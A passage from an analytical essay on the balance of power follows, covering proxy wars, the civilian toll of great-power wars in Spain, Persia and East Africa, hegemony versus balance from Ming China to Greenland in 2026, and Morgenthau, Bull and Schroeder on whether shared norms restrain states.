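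Patrons may also want things that the local fighters don't. *Blocking Resolution* found that civil wars are harder to end when outside states pursue aims of their own. Any settlement needs the agreement of each of these states, and they have less reason to compromise than the people suffering from the war. Jungmin Han counts the pairs of states that support opposite sides, and argues that more pairs make peace less likely. In Angola, the United States and South Africa opposed the Soviet Union and Cuba, which makes four pairs.

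It is hard to prove that intervention makes wars longer, because outsiders may be more likely to join wars that are already hard to end. To address this, *External interventions and the duration of civil wars* estimates how likely intervention was in each war, then uses that expected intervention in place of what actually happened. Wars with more expected intervention lasted longer. The method depends on how accurate those estimates are, but it is better than comparing wars with and without intervention.

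The broad historical pattern fits too. Hironaka calculates that the average civil war lasted one and a half years between 1900 and 1944 and more than four years in the second half of the century. Many of the later wars took place in new and weak states, which could also explain some of the increase. Anderson notes in the University of Toronto Mississauga's *Conflict Management* that civil wars became fewer and on average shorter after the Cold War. Rival interventions were also comparatively rare in those years, according to a review of his book *Wars Without End* (2025).

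Angola is a partial exception. Cuban and South African troops had left by 1991, and the superpowers had stopped competing there. But the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi rejected his defeat in the 1992 election and kept fighting until government soldiers killed him in 2002. He paid for weapons by selling diamonds and the government paid by selling oil, so the two armies that outside money had helped build could now support themselves.

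### Why did some states gain while others became battlefields?

Afghanistan both benefited and suffered from great-power rivalry within thirty years. By 1960 it had received about 6 per cent of all Soviet-bloc and Chinese economic aid, or roughly $200 million, and it was also taking American money. The Soviet Union built a road tunnel through the Hindu Kush, and the United States built an airport at Kandahar. In 1980 Soviet troops were fighting American-backed rebels there, although Afghanistan's location and the two rivals had not changed.

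The main change was inside Afghanistan, where a communist coup in April 1978 ended the country's neutrality and the new government's policies set off revolts across the country. The Soviet Union feared losing a government it had backed, and invaded in December 1979. The United States no longer had a neutral government to compete for, but it could make the occupation harder to sustain by arming the rebels.

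A client therefore needs both a good location and a government with enough control of the country to deliver what it promises a patron. Nasser could decide for Egypt whom to buy weapons from and whose engineers to let in. In Angola in 1975, three movements were fighting for power, and each could align with a different patron. A patron that failed to win over one movement could back another, so outside support armed the rival movements instead of securing the country's alignment.

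What the rivals want also matters. A patron that wants a vote, an air base or the prestige of building a dam needs a cooperative government, and it can't get one by ruining the country. If a patron only wants to keep its rival out or wear it down, a ruined country may serve almost as well. The patron in the example that would pay no more than 5 is of this kind. Many patrons have both kinds of aim, and what they do depends on which is cheaper to achieve.

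Freedom to switch patrons gives a client more leverage, but as Portugal showed, freedom to refuse may be enough. Both are dangerous if a patron fears losing the client more than it fears using force. The Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956 after the Hungarian government announced that it was leaving the Soviet alliance, and the United States did not come to Hungary's aid. A client can't really play two powers against each other when one will use force to keep it and the other won't fight to defend it.

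Great powers are more likely to offer weaker countries aid when using force is dangerous for the great powers themselves. Nuclear weapons made the superpowers very reluctant to fight each other directly, which encouraged them to compete through aid, but they could also compete by arming factions in weaker countries. A weaker country benefits only if its patrons avoid both attacking it directly and fighting a proxy war there. Nuclear deterrence between the patrons doesn't guarantee either kind of restraint.

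The last condition, that the rivals can't collude, applies only to a client with something to offer the rivals. People caught in a proxy war may want the patrons to make a deal. In September 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop arming the opposing sides in Afghanistan from January 1992. The government in Kabul fell that April, though the victorious factions then fought one another and destroyed much of the city.

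Cooperation between the superpowers worked better for Namibia, Angola's southern neighbour, which South Africa had ruled since the First World War. In December 1988, American diplomats, with Soviet help, brokered an agreement that exchanged the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola for Namibian independence, which came in March 1990.

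## Who pays when a war is fought to restore the balance?

During the Cold War the superpowers mostly fought through other people's armies. In earlier centuries the great powers usually fought a would-be hegemon themselves, and the best-known theorists of the balance considered such wars part of how it works. Many of the people who died in these wars lived in places whose strength no statesman had counted in the balance.

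### War as an instrument of the balance

Bull counts war among the five institutions of the society of states. In *War and International Order* (1977), a chapter of *The Anarchical Society*, he writes that it "has been in the past such an institution, and remains one". He did not think war was good in itself, and he thought states shared an interest in limiting it. But he ranked the survival of the system of states above peace, and a state close to dominance may give way only to force. Threats of force also depend on states sometimes going to war, because a conqueror would soon stop believing the threats of a coalition that never fought.

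In the 1948 edition of *Politics Among Nations* (p. 156), Morgenthau traced most wars of the modern state system to the balance of power. Because power is hard to measure, each government wants a margin of safety, which looks to its rivals like a bid for superiority. A state that sees its margin shrinking has a reason to fight before the margin is gone. In 1914 Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, wanted war soon because he expected Russia to be too strong within about three years.

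A government deciding whether to fight mostly counts its own losses. In the terms used earlier for Fénelon's arch, war is in its self-interest when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. Suppose that fighting now would remove a 30 per cent chance of a later hegemon (*p*), and that a great power would lose 100 units under that hegemon (*L*). It should accept any war in which it would lose less than 30 units (*c*). A loss of 40 units to a neutral country in the same war would not change this calculation.

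### Germans, Poles and Spaniards under Napoleon

The allies who defeated Napoleon declared in the treaty of Chaumont, in March 1814, that they aimed to maintain a balance of power in Europe. By then they and the French had fought across the German and Polish lands several times. In the winter of 1806–07 the French and Russian armies lived off the villages of East Prussia and northern Poland, taking grain, cattle and horses and pulling down houses for firewood. Napoleon's army crossed much of the same country in 1812 on its way to Russia, and the survivors brought typhus back with them.

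Typhus, which lice carry, then spread with the armies of 1813. In Mainz it killed about 2,400 townspeople, roughly a tenth of the population, as well as many thousands of French soldiers. Friedrich Prinzing, a German doctor who studied wartime epidemics, estimated a century later that typhus had killed 200,000 to 300,000 people in Germany in 1813 and 1814. He extrapolated from incomplete local records, and historians have no comparable total for the Polish lands.

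Some smaller tolls are better documented. Around Christmas 1813 Marshal Davout, who was holding Hamburg for Napoleon against an allied siege, began expelling residents who had not stored enough food. More than 20,000 had to leave. A monument in neighbouring Altona commemorates 1,138 of them who died there of cold, hunger and disease.

In Spain, the second siege of Zaragoza ended in February 1809. By the usual estimate, it killed about 54,000 soldiers and civilians, only about 6,000 of them in the fighting. Famine followed in 1811 and 1812, after bad harvests, years of French requisitions and a guerrilla war that made the roads unsafe. The traditional figure for Madrid alone is 20,000 deaths. In August 1813, British and Portuguese soldiers sacked San Sebastián, whose people they had come to free, and most of the city burned down.

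Estimates of Spanish deaths, including soldiers, commonly run from 215,000 to 375,000. Some estimates of total population loss exceed half a million because they add the children who would have been born in peacetime. Spain had no reliable census between 1797 and 1857, so all these figures depend on parish registers and assumptions about normal population growth. Estimates of civilian deaths in the Napoleonic Wars as a whole range from about 750,000 to 3 million.

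The effort to restore the balance is only partly to blame for all of this. The war in Spain began because Napoleon deposed the Spanish royal family and gave the throne to his brother, and typhus reached Germany in 1813 partly because Napoleon had invaded Russia.

### Neutral Persia

Persia declared its neutrality on 1 November 1914, but *Persia/Iran* (Atabaki 2016) describes how little that meant, because Russian troops had occupied the north since 1911. The prime minister asked Russia to withdraw them because they gave the Ottomans a pretext to invade. The Russian ambassador asked what guarantee there was that Turkish troops would not replace them. This was the commitment problem that Fazal describes for buffer states. Unlike Belgium, Persia had no guarantor willing to fight for its neutrality. The Ottomans invaded the west and north-west, and British troops occupied parts of the south,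 partly to protect the oil that their navy was coming to depend on.

Far more Persians died of hunger and disease than in battle, and the armies contributed to the hunger. In November 1915 British troops bought up the entire grain store of Sistan, in the south-east. In Khorasan, in the north-east, Russian troops closed the roads to all grain not meant for their own army. The British and Russian forces and the oil industry also requisitioned mules and camels, and Atabaki reports that in many areas moving grain often came to cost more than growing it. Drought began in 1916, and Persian dealers and bakers hoarded what grain there was. By February 1918 there was famine all over the country, along with cholera, typhus and typhoid. Influenza arrived later that year.

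Estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of about thirty. Alalaq's *Famines in History, Persian Famine of 1917* cites a Persian source that gave about 300,000 for the war years. The historians Ervand Abrahamian and Homa Katouzian put deaths from hunger and disease at about 2 million. Mohammad Gholi Majd argues for 8 to 10 million, but he assumes that Persia had 19 million people before the famine. If the population was about 11 million, a more usual estimate, his toll would mean that most of the country died. Two million is the most widely accepted figure, though it is not based on a census.

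Dividing that figure by cause is even harder. Abrahamian attributes most of the deaths to epidemics, especially influenza. Amir Afkhami puts the deaths from influenza alone at between 900,000 and 2.4 million, an estimate Willem Floor considers much too high. The causes also overlap, because starving people die more easily of infections.

The war does not account for every death either. Persia had a severe famine in 1870–72 without any foreign armies, and influenza killed millions in countries that were at peace. But occupation made a bad harvest much more dangerous, because it removed the grain reserves and the animals that could have carried food to starving people. Away from the Western Front's *The First World War* quotes a British diplomat who wrote that Persia had suffered "violations and sufferings not endured by any other neutral country". Persia sent a delegation to the Paris peace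 conference in 1919 to ask for compensation, but the conference refused to hear it.

### Carriers and villagers in East Africa

Britain and its allies fought a much smaller German force in East Africa until November 1918. There were few all-weather roads or railways, and insect-borne disease killed pack animals, so people had to carry the armies' supplies. Hay and Burke (2025) estimate in *African manpower statistics for the British Forces in East Africa, 1914-18* that the colonial powers raised more than a million people there. Britain recruited its carriers largely by compulsion.

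Disease killed far more carriers than fighting did. For *Deaths and Statistics* (2026), Hay and Burke recovered the names of 3,422 dead carriers from scattered archives. Of the 3,137 whose cause of death is recorded, 3,066 died of disease and 56 in action or of wounds. Dysentery killed more than 1,000, mainly because of contaminated food and poor sanitation. Officers also sent people from the cool highlands to the malarial coast, and lowlanders to the uplands, where many caught pneumonia. The names cover only about 4 per cent of carriers' deaths, and many come from hospital and regimental returns, so the sample probably misses men who collapsed alone on the march, but even a large error would leave disease as the main cause by a wide margin.

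After the war, British officials counted between 40,000 and 50,000 dead carriers. In 1978 the historian Geoffrey Hodges raised the toll to about 100,000 by assuming that all 42,476 men whom the records grouped together as dead, deserted or missing had died. Other writers reached 300,000 by using "wastage" figures, which include everyone who left the service for any reason. Hay and Burke went back to the wartime returns and arrived at 88,285 East African deaths in British service, including soldiers.

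| Part of the estimate | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Recorded deaths of carriers and other labourers | 50,930 |
| Recorded deaths of soldiers | 5,125 |
| Unrecorded influenza deaths | 9,621 |
| Missing carriers presumed dead | 19,312 |
| Others left out of the official figures | 3,297 |
| Total | 88,285 |

Deaths among the missing are the least certain large part of the toll. Officials had listed about 136,000 carriers as deserted or missing without distinguishing between the two. Hay and Burke therefore assumed that these carriers had died at the same rate as those whose fate was known. In Kenya, 25,891 of the 151,395 carriers whose fate was known had died, or 17.1 per cent. Applying that rate to the 27,794 missing Kenyans gives 4,753 presumed deaths.

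That rate could be too high or too low. Most of the missing came from German East Africa, where the fighting was, and many could walk home. Others may have deserted because they were already ill, or died trying to reach a distant village. The total ranges from about 69,000 if every missing carrier survived to about 205,000 if every one died.

We know much less about the villagers. According to the Africa Research Institute, German colonial troops took crops and animals without payment and forced about 300,000 men, women and children to work as carriers. In parts of the colony nobody could sow or harvest in 1916–17, while 150,000 Allied troops criss-crossed it pursuing the Germans. Famine struck much of eastern Africa in 1917–18, and influenza infected people already weak.

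1914-1918-Online's *War Losses (Africa)* (2015) puts civilian deaths in East Africa at 365,500, in addition to more than 154,800 deaths among labourers serving all the colonial powers. The civilian figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on a projection of what the population would have been without the war, in places with no reliable census. In a region of 15 million people, a 1 per cent error in that projection would change the toll by 150,000. The figure also does not separate deaths from violence, hunger and disease. 1914-1918-Online's *Food and Nutrition Africa* points to only one careful study of famine, which covers central Tanzania from 1917 to 1920. A common estimate for that area is 30,000 deaths among about 150,000 people.

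### Would hegemony have been worse?

Defenders of the balance can accept all these figures and reply that a successful conqueror would have done more harm. We have to test this with the bystander's own *L* and *c*. In the earlier example, fighting removed a 30 per cent chance of a hegemon. A neutral country that would lose 20 units under that hegemon gains 6 on average from its removal, so it is worse off overall if the war does it 40 units of harm. *L* should include harm from the wars that the hegemon would go on to fight, and *c* should exclude deaths from droughts and epidemics that would have happened anyway.

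The reply is fairly convincing in the case of many Germans and Spaniards. Napoleon's supremacy did not bring peace. He demanded money and recruits from the states he controlled. Some 30,000 Bavarians marched to Russia with him in 1812, and only a few thousand returned. Many Spaniards showed by fighting that they thought resistance was worth great suffering, though others served the government of Napoleon's brother Joseph.

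It is much weaker for the Poles. Napoleon had created the Duchy of Warsaw in 1807 out of land that Prussia had taken in the partitions. His protection required heavy taxes and many soldiers from the duchy, but it was the nearest thing to a Polish state since 1795. After his defeat, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided it among themselves. The restoration also hurt Frankfurt's Jews, because the city withdrew the equal citizenship they had gained under French influence.

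The answer is unclear for Persia. Britain and Russia were fighting to stop Germany from dominating Europe, but they had also divided Persia into zones in 1907. Some Persian politicians preferred Germany because it was strong and far away. They set up a rival government in the west, which collapsed when Russian troops took Kermanshah in 1916. A victorious Germany might have left Persia more freedom, or it might have handed the north-west to its Ottoman ally. Either way, the worst losses came from how the armies supplied themselves, and the armies could have left more grain and pack animals behind without giving up the war against Germany.

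The reply fails in East Africa, mainly because the campaign there did so little to prevent German hegemony. The German commander, Paul von Lettow-Vorbeck, hoped to draw Allied troops away from Europe, but most of those he drew were Indian, South African or African, and few would otherwise have fought in France. 1914-1918-Online argues that the fighting in Europe decided who got the German colonies, and that the Allies would probably have taken them even if nobody had fought in Africa. So *p* was close to zero for this campaign. *L* is harder to judge. German rule had been brutal, and its suppression of the Maji Maji revolt of 1905–07 killed perhaps 75,000 to 300,000 people, mostly through famine. But Kenyans were already under colonial rule, and a German victory might have meant exchanging British rule for German. About 17 per cent of the carriers recruited in Kenya died, compared with roughly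 10 per cent of the men Britain mobilised.

The Second World War is the strongest example in support of the reply. German officials planning the invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 wrote that tens of millions of people there would become superfluous and would die or have to move to Siberia. Germany murdered about 6 million Jews before the Allies stopped it. For Jews, Poles and many others Germany threatened, almost any war that could stop it was better than a German victory.

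Even in that war, some bystanders suffered far more than they needed to. Between 2 and 3 million people died in the Bengal famine of 1943. Japan had cut off rice from Burma, wartime spending had driven up prices, and British officials had confiscated or destroyed boats to keep them out of the hands of Japanese invaders. Bengalis might well have suffered as badly under Japan, whose occupation contributed to a famine in northern Vietnam that killed at least several hundred thousand people in 1944–45. But the British government could probably have sent Bengal more grain and still defeated Japan.

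## Do weak states fare better under one dominant power or under a balance?

One argument for a hegemon is that it would spare weak states from wars between great powers. Many of the Persians and East Africans who died in the First World War might have lived if no rival great powers had existed to fight it. *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) credits the American-led system with the most stable, secure and prosperous 80 years in history, while acknowledging the wars and injustices of that period. But the United States faced a rival superpower for more than half of that time, so the balance of power may deserve some of the credit.

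### What changes when there is no rival

The rest of the case concerns the fear that Fazal thinks endangers buffer states, that a rival will seize them first. A secure hegemon has no such worry. In the earlier inequality, A takes C when

*q* × *H* > *k* + *r* × *W*

Here *q* × *H* is the expected harm from letting a rival take C, *k* is the net loss from taking it, and *r* × *W* is the expected loss from fighting the rival over it. Without a rival, *q* and *r* are both zero, so A takes C only if *k* is negative, meaning that A gains more from the conquest than it loses.

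Suppose *q* is 30 per cent, *H* is 10 and *W* is 20. The table compares two countries. A would lose 1 unit by taking the first and gain 1 unit by taking the second.

| Situation | Country that costs 1 to take | Country that yields a profit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A is a secure hegemon | 0 against 1: left alone | 0 against −1: taken |
| A has a rival with a 5 per cent chance of fighting | 3 against 2: taken | 3 against 0: taken |
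| A has a rival with a 25 per cent chance of fighting | 3 against 6: left alone | 3 against 4: left alone |

Hegemony therefore removes one motive for conquest and one obstacle to it. A poor or stubborn country may be safer under a hegemon because nobody wants it for its own sake, but a rich and weakly defended one may be worse off because only the risk of a wider war had protected it.

The example also leaves out what happens to a country that nobody conquers. A state has protection if others do not attack it, and autonomy if its government makes its own decisions. A hegemon can protect a state while taking away much of its autonomy.

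### China and its neighbours

The best-known case of a peaceful hegemony is China's in early modern East Asia. In *East Asia Before the West* (2010), the political scientist David Kang counted only two wars among China, Korea, Vietnam and Japan between 1368 and 1841: China's invasion of Vietnam in 1407 and Japan's invasion of Korea in 1592. By comparison, Britain and France fought seven major wars against each other between 1689 and 1815. Korea and Vietnam sent tribute and acknowledged the Chinese emperor's higher rank, and China mostly let them govern themselves. Kang, Shaw and Fu checked this picture against Chinese and Korean sources in *Measuring War in Early Modern East Asia, 1368-1841* (2016). They attribute the peace to a hierarchy that all these states accepted, and not simply to China's greater strength.

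The Ming dynasty protected Korea by sending tens of thousands of soldiers to fight Japan in the 1590s, although it was also defending China, which the Japanese ruler had said he would conquer next. But the Ming annexed Vietnam in 1407 and left only after twenty years of rule and a long rebellion. Vietnam then resumed paying tribute, and China left it alone for most of the next four centuries, perhaps partly because the Ming had learned how high *k* was.

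Kang's count makes the hierarchy look safer for weak states than it was, because it leaves out the Manchu invasions of Korea in 1627 and 1636, before the Manchus conquered China. Korea had stayed loyal to the Ming, and the Manchus forced it to switch allegiance and took two of the king's sons as hostages. A hegemon's loyal client can be in great danger when another power is about to replace the hegemon.

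China also did not defend some of its tributaries. It sent no troops when Vietnam conquered most of its southern neighbor Champa in 1471, or when a Japanese lord subdued the Ryukyu Islands in 1609.

Peoples who rejected the hierarchy fared much worse. In the 1750s China's Qing dynasty destroyed the Zunghar state in Central Asia, and most of the Zunghars died of violence or smallpox. The Qing had made treaties with Russia in 1689 and 1727, which helped leave the Zunghars with no great power to turn to.

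### What American protection buys

David Lake, another political scientist, thinks hierarchy between states often rests on a bargain in which the dominant state provides order and the subordinate state accepts the other's right to give certain commands. In *Escape from the State of Nature* (2007), he found that states in such a relationship with the United States spent significantly less of their income on defence.

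Lake measured how subordinate a state was to the United States in security matters by the number of American troops there, relative to its population, and by whether it had allies that were not also American allies. The highest-ranking state in 1995 scores 1 on this index. Williams re-analysed Lake's data for 1950 to 2000 in a teaching text, *Rules and Enforcement*. By his estimates, a state scoring 0.1 higher on the index spent about 14 per cent less on defence as a share of GDP, with a margin of error of about 5 to 22 per cent. The predicted chance of starting an armed dispute in a given year also fell, from as much as 8 per cent at the bottom of the index to below 1 per cent at scores between 2 and 3, though very few states scored that high. Economic dependence on the United States had no clear link with either outcome.

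*Regional hierarchy* (Lake 2009) reports that subordinate states also trade more and are more likely to get help in a crisis. In return, they are more likely to follow the dominant state into its wars. Nearly all the Latin American states joined the United States in both world wars, although most contributed little. Denmark suffered heavier losses in Afghanistan, where more than 40 of its soldiers died.

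Not all protected states save on defence. Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2017), in *Regions of Hierarchy and Security*, cite their earlier finding that NATO members spent more on defence as the United States sent them more troops. Widjaja (2019), in *Trust and Threat*, a student thesis, points out that the Baltic states spent about 2 per cent of GDP on defence, almost twice the share spent by Spain and Italy, which are much larger. He also found that NATO and EU members closer to Moscow tended to spend more. American protection may let a state spend less only if it doesn't expect to need its own army soon.

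It is also unclear whether a small defence budget is good for a weak state. The government can spend the money on something else, but it will find it harder to resist other states, including its protector. Panama had the highest score on Lake's index in 1995. Six years earlier, the United States had invaded Panama, partly from bases it already had there, and seized its ruler, Manuel Noriega. Many Panamanians were glad to be rid of Noriega, and the United States handed over the Panama Canal on schedule in 1999, but the American bases had protected Panama only from other countries, not from the United States itself.

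Lake's data are also limited evidence about how weak states fare under a single superpower, because the Soviet Union existed for about four-fifths of the period he studied. A weak state that relied on the United States for protection in those years was joining one side of a balance.

Lake argues that bases and fleets are expensive to set up, but that a dominant state can then protect additional countries in the same region cheaply, and can therefore ask for less control over them in return. But a dominant state with no competitors does not have to ask for less, and in the earlier bidding example a client with only one patron gained almost nothing.

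### Having somewhere else to turn

Yugoslavia illustrates how a second great power can help a weak state. Its communist leader, Josip Broz Tito, quarrelled with Stalin in 1948, and the Soviet bloc imposed an economic blockade. The United States sent economic aid and, from 1951, weapons. The Soviet Union did not invade, and in 1955 its new leaders came to Belgrade to repair relations. Yugoslavia's own army and difficult terrain probably mattered too, but without Western help Tito might have had to give in.

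The same argument suggests that a patron will treat its clients better if it fears driving them to a rival. This helped Yugoslavia because it could change its alignment and survive. It didn't help Hungary in 1956, and it did little for Caribbean states during most of the Cold War, when the United States was by far the strongest power in the region. Many weak states can live under a local hegemon even when the world as a whole is in balance. When American troops landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965 to keep the left out of power, other Latin American governments helped turn the intervention into a multilateral mission.

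Nuno Monteiro argued in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that a world with one superpower is peaceful only in the sense that great powers can't fight each other. A weak state on bad terms with the superpower has no other great power to protect it, so it has a strong reason to arm itself, perhaps with nuclear weapons. The superpower may then attack before the weapons are ready. If it withdraws from the region instead, the weak states there may fight one another.

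By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war in 13 of the first 22 years after the Cold War, or 59 per cent of the time. Great powers had spent 16 per cent of their time at war during the Cold War and 18 per cent in the multipolar system before it. The 2003 invasion of Iraq fits his argument well, because Saddam Hussein had no patron and the American government feared weapons that he turned out not to have.

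These percentages are weaker evidence than they look, because the recent figure depends on one country and a few wars, two of which became long occupations. It also counts years rather than deaths, and the Korean and Vietnam wars killed far more people than any of the American wars on Monteiro's list. His argument about who is in danger is more convincing than his claim that a single superpower makes the world more warlike. States that cooperate with the superpower may be very safe, while those that defy it have no other great power to turn to for help.

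### How often does a balance fail?

A weak state that prefers a balance also has to consider whether it will last. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) studied eight systems: those in which Assyria, Rome and Qin rose, the Greek cities and Persia, ancient India, later East Asia, and the Aztec and Inca regions of the Americas. In most of them, one power eventually came to dominate, and efforts to balance did little to explain why this didn't happen in the others. A longer survey in the companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), found that lopsided distributions of power were about as common as balanced ones.

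This is evidence against the idea that a balance always returns. Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), which summarises a review of four books, concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. But a balance that will eventually fail may still protect a state for a long time, as the Chinese system that Qin destroyed had lasted more than four centuries.

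Victoria Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004) dates the start of that system to 656 BC. For three centuries, one state after another tried to dominate it, and the others stopped each one. This did not save the weak, since more than a hundred small states disappeared during the same period.

Qin began reforms in 356 BC. It replaced nobles with officials chosen for ability, gave land to registered men so that it could tax them, and introduced universal conscription. Before then, Qin had started only 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. Between 356 and 221 BC, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51.

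Qin's rivals responded with an alliance only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat it without stopping its rise. Resistance was weak partly because the six rivals kept attacking one another, in 27 of the 95 wars, and partly because Qi looked at least as dangerous as Qin for decades. Zhao had one of the best armies and might have helped keep Qin in check. That did not protect Zhongshan, a medium-sized neighbour, which Zhao used its army to conquer.

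Qin was also skilled at dividing its enemies. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about a third of a mile) to abandon his alliance with Qi, and then handed over only 6. In 247 BC an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, pushed Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, and the king of Wei dismissed him.

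By about 257 BC Qin held roughly half the territory in the system, and Hui thinks the other states together could no longer match it. Qin then conquered the states that had once been strong enough to balance it, starting with Han in 230 BC, followed by Zhao, Wei, Chu, Yan and finally Qi in 221.

Hegemony ended the wars between states, but the new emperor demanded so much tax, labour and military service from his subjects that revolts spread across the empire soon after his death. His dynasty collapsed in 206 BC, though the Han dynasty soon rebuilt the empire.

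### Greenland

Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark with about 57,000 people. Its recent history shows how a close ally of a dominant power can lose confidence in that power's protection. Denmark is a founding member of NATO, and a 1951 agreement gives the United States broad rights to station forces on the island. But in January 2025 President Trump refused to rule out military or economic coercion to acquire Greenland.

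The pressure increased a year later. On 6 January 2026 the White House said that using the military was "always an option". The same day, the leaders of Denmark and six other European countries said that only Denmark and Greenland could decide the island's future. Several European governments then sent small numbers of soldiers there for a Danish-led exercise. On 17 January Trump announced tariffs on Denmark and seven other European countries, which would start at 10 per cent, rise to 25 per cent in June and last until they agreed to a sale. Four days later he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that he would not use force. After meeting NATO's secretary general, he dropped the tariffs, saying that the two of them had the framework of a deal.

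Trump argued that Russia or China would take Greenland if the United States did not. Fazal thinks this fear endangers buffer states, so the United States was not behaving like a hegemon with no rivals to worry about. But the 1951 agreement already allowed the United States to defend the island. Trump told the *New York Times* that ownership was psychologically important to him, and extra bases would not have given him ownership.

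Denmark could not realistically turn to Russia or China, but it had other partners. The European Union had prepared retaliatory tariffs on 93 billion euros' worth of American goods. Stock markets had fallen, and some Republicans in Congress opposed taking Greenland. It is unclear which of these changed Trump's mind, or whether he ever meant to use force. Still, Denmark was better placed than a country whose only important partner was the United States.

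A Danish law of 2009 recognises Greenlanders' right to become independent, and most of Greenland's political parties want to use it eventually. But Greenlanders could not defend the island themselves, and the nearest strong protector, the United States, has been trying to acquire it. Their prime minister, Jens-Frederik Nielsen, said in January 2026 that if they had to choose between the United States and Denmark at that moment, they would choose Denmark.

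## Does a balance restrain its members only when they share moral standards?

Qin cheated the king of Chu out of territory it had promised him, and within a century it had conquered all its rivals. No state in modern Europe conquered all of its rivals. In *Politics Among Nations*, Morgenthau argued that the balance of power explained only part of this difference, and that the rest came from moral standards European rulers shared.

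### Why Morgenthau thought the balance was not enough

The margin of safety that Morgenthau thought every state wants has no natural limit. Suppose A and B are each estimated to have 10 units of strength, but true strength may be 20 per cent above or below any estimate, including a government's estimate of its own. B may have 12, so A needs an estimated 15 to be sure of matching it. B must then allow for an A with 18, and needs an estimated 22.5. Each round multiplies the requirement by one and a half.

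Yet eighteenth-century wars between great powers usually ended with the transfer of a province or some colonies. Morgenthau concluded that rulers must have restrained themselves by accepting the balance as the framework for their rivalry before it could restrain them.

Morgenthau cites Fénelon and Vattel, who both described Europe as a kind of republic, and Edward Gibbon, the historian of Rome's decline. In 1781 Gibbon wrote that Europe's states shared a system of arts, laws and manners, and that their wars were "temperate and undecisive contests". He thought both fear and shame restrained rulers. Morgenthau also cites Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who described a Europe joined by religion, customs, literature and trade, and solid enough to survive constant agitation. But Rousseau also thought these close ties made European quarrels almost as cruel as civil wars, so he is poor support for the idea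 that they encouraged moderation.

Morgenthau thought a small class shared this morality. Princes and their ministers spoke French, married into one another's families and agreed on what a gentleman could not do. Ministers could also go to work for another state. When Bismarck was leaving his post as Prussian ambassador to Russia in 1862, the tsar asked whether he would like to enter the Russian service, and Bismarck politely declined.

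In Morgenthau's view, nationalism and democracy destroyed this society. Moral rules work on the consciences of individuals. A prince who broke his word had to face his relatives and peers, whereas an elected minister answered to his own nation and might be out of office within a year. Nations also began to treat their own values as standards for all mankind, so compromise with a rival came to look like treason. Morgenthau published this in 1948, when the United States and the Soviet Union each had a creed it considered universal.

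### Balances by accident and by design

Bull also thought that the members of a lasting balance must have something in common, but it could be less than an aristocratic code. In his terms, states form a system when they have enough contact that each must take the others into account. They form a society when they also recognise some common interests and values, accept common rules and work together in shared institutions.

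A balance can arise by accident in a mere system. Bull described this as a moment of deadlock between two powers trying to destroy each other, and saw no reason to expect it to last. In a society, states can maintain a balance deliberately, which requires each to limit its own ambitions as well as those of others. Two governments could do this while despising each other's beliefs, as long as both wanted to survive and expected the other to follow the rules.

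Little (2007), in *The Balance of Power in International Relations*, places Morgenthau closer to Bull than to Waltz. Morgenthau's doubts about whether power can be measured point towards Little's associational balance, which great powers maintain by agreement, rather than an adversarial one, which arises from their hostility. If nobody can measure power, governments have to agree on what counts as a balance. But they can agree without sharing moral standards, since two rivals can settle on a frontier because it is easy to recognise.

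Both kinds of balance can exist at once. Bull thought that even in a major war, when enemies deny having anything in common, the idea of a society goes "underground" but still influences what they do.

### What changed after 1815

In *The 19th-Century International System*, the historian Paul Schroeder (1986) disputes that the eighteenth century was moderate, arguing that its great powers routinely tried to partition one another or reduce one another to the second rank. He cites estimates of about 1.86 million battlefield deaths in European wars between 1715 and 1792, against 635,000 between 1815 and 1914. The annual rate was nearly four times as high in the earlier period, and between seven and eight times as high after adjusting for the growth of Europe's population. These figures exclude the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War. Schroeder warns that they are unreliable, but only a very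 large error could account for the difference.

Schroeder attributes the restraint of nineteenth-century statesmen to a change in the rules they worked under. After 1815 the great powers guaranteed one another's existence and status, settled disputes at conferences, and kept most colonial quarrels out of European politics. He doesn't think these statesmen were better people than their predecessors, who had also longed for a durable peace in 1713 and 1763 but failed to get one. Lack of money, which Sofka thinks limited eighteenth-century wars, can't explain the later restraint, because nineteenth-century governments could afford much larger armies.

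The new rules also gave smaller states a recognised place. Schroeder calls them "intermediary bodies", which kept the great powers apart and gave them something to manage together. The German Confederation, for example, joined several dozen states under the joint leadership of Austria and Prussia. Neither power could easily have absorbed a member without wrecking an arrangement that both needed. Smaller states could even obstruct the great powers. Bavaria and Württemberg resisted them over the form of the Confederation, and the Dutch and Belgians delayed their own settlement with each other for most of the 1830s.

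Schroeder claims that small European states could feel more confident between 1815 and 1848 than at any time before or since that no great power would annex them. The claim is doubtful for later periods, because Luxembourg had little to fear from its neighbours when he wrote, but he is probably right about the contrast with the eighteenth century. He attributes this confidence to the great powers' "healthy realism", by which he means that they recognised how much their own independence depended on that of smaller states.

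Only states that had survived the settlement enjoyed this security, and the settlement gave Genoa to the kingdom of Sardinia and left Poland divided. Schroeder treats Poland as an exception, but thinks restoring it in 1815 would have strengthened Russia, since the plan Prince Adam Czartoryski put to the tsar would have joined the restored kingdom permanently to Russia. The partitioning powers promised to respect Polish nationality and give their Polish lands separate institutions, but they kept these promises badly.

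A small state's people could not always choose their government either. Austrian troops put down revolutions in Naples and Piedmont in 1821, and the Neapolitans lost the constitution they had just won. Schroeder counts the suppression among the period's diplomatic successes because it caused no serious quarrel among the powers.

The revolutions of 1848 partly test whether shared beliefs or rules mattered more. They discredited the conservative outlook that had united many of Europe's rulers, and fighting broke out across the continent. Yet no two great powers went to war with each other, and no international boundary had changed by the time the fighting ended. Schroeder takes this as evidence that the system no longer depended on the beliefs of 1815.

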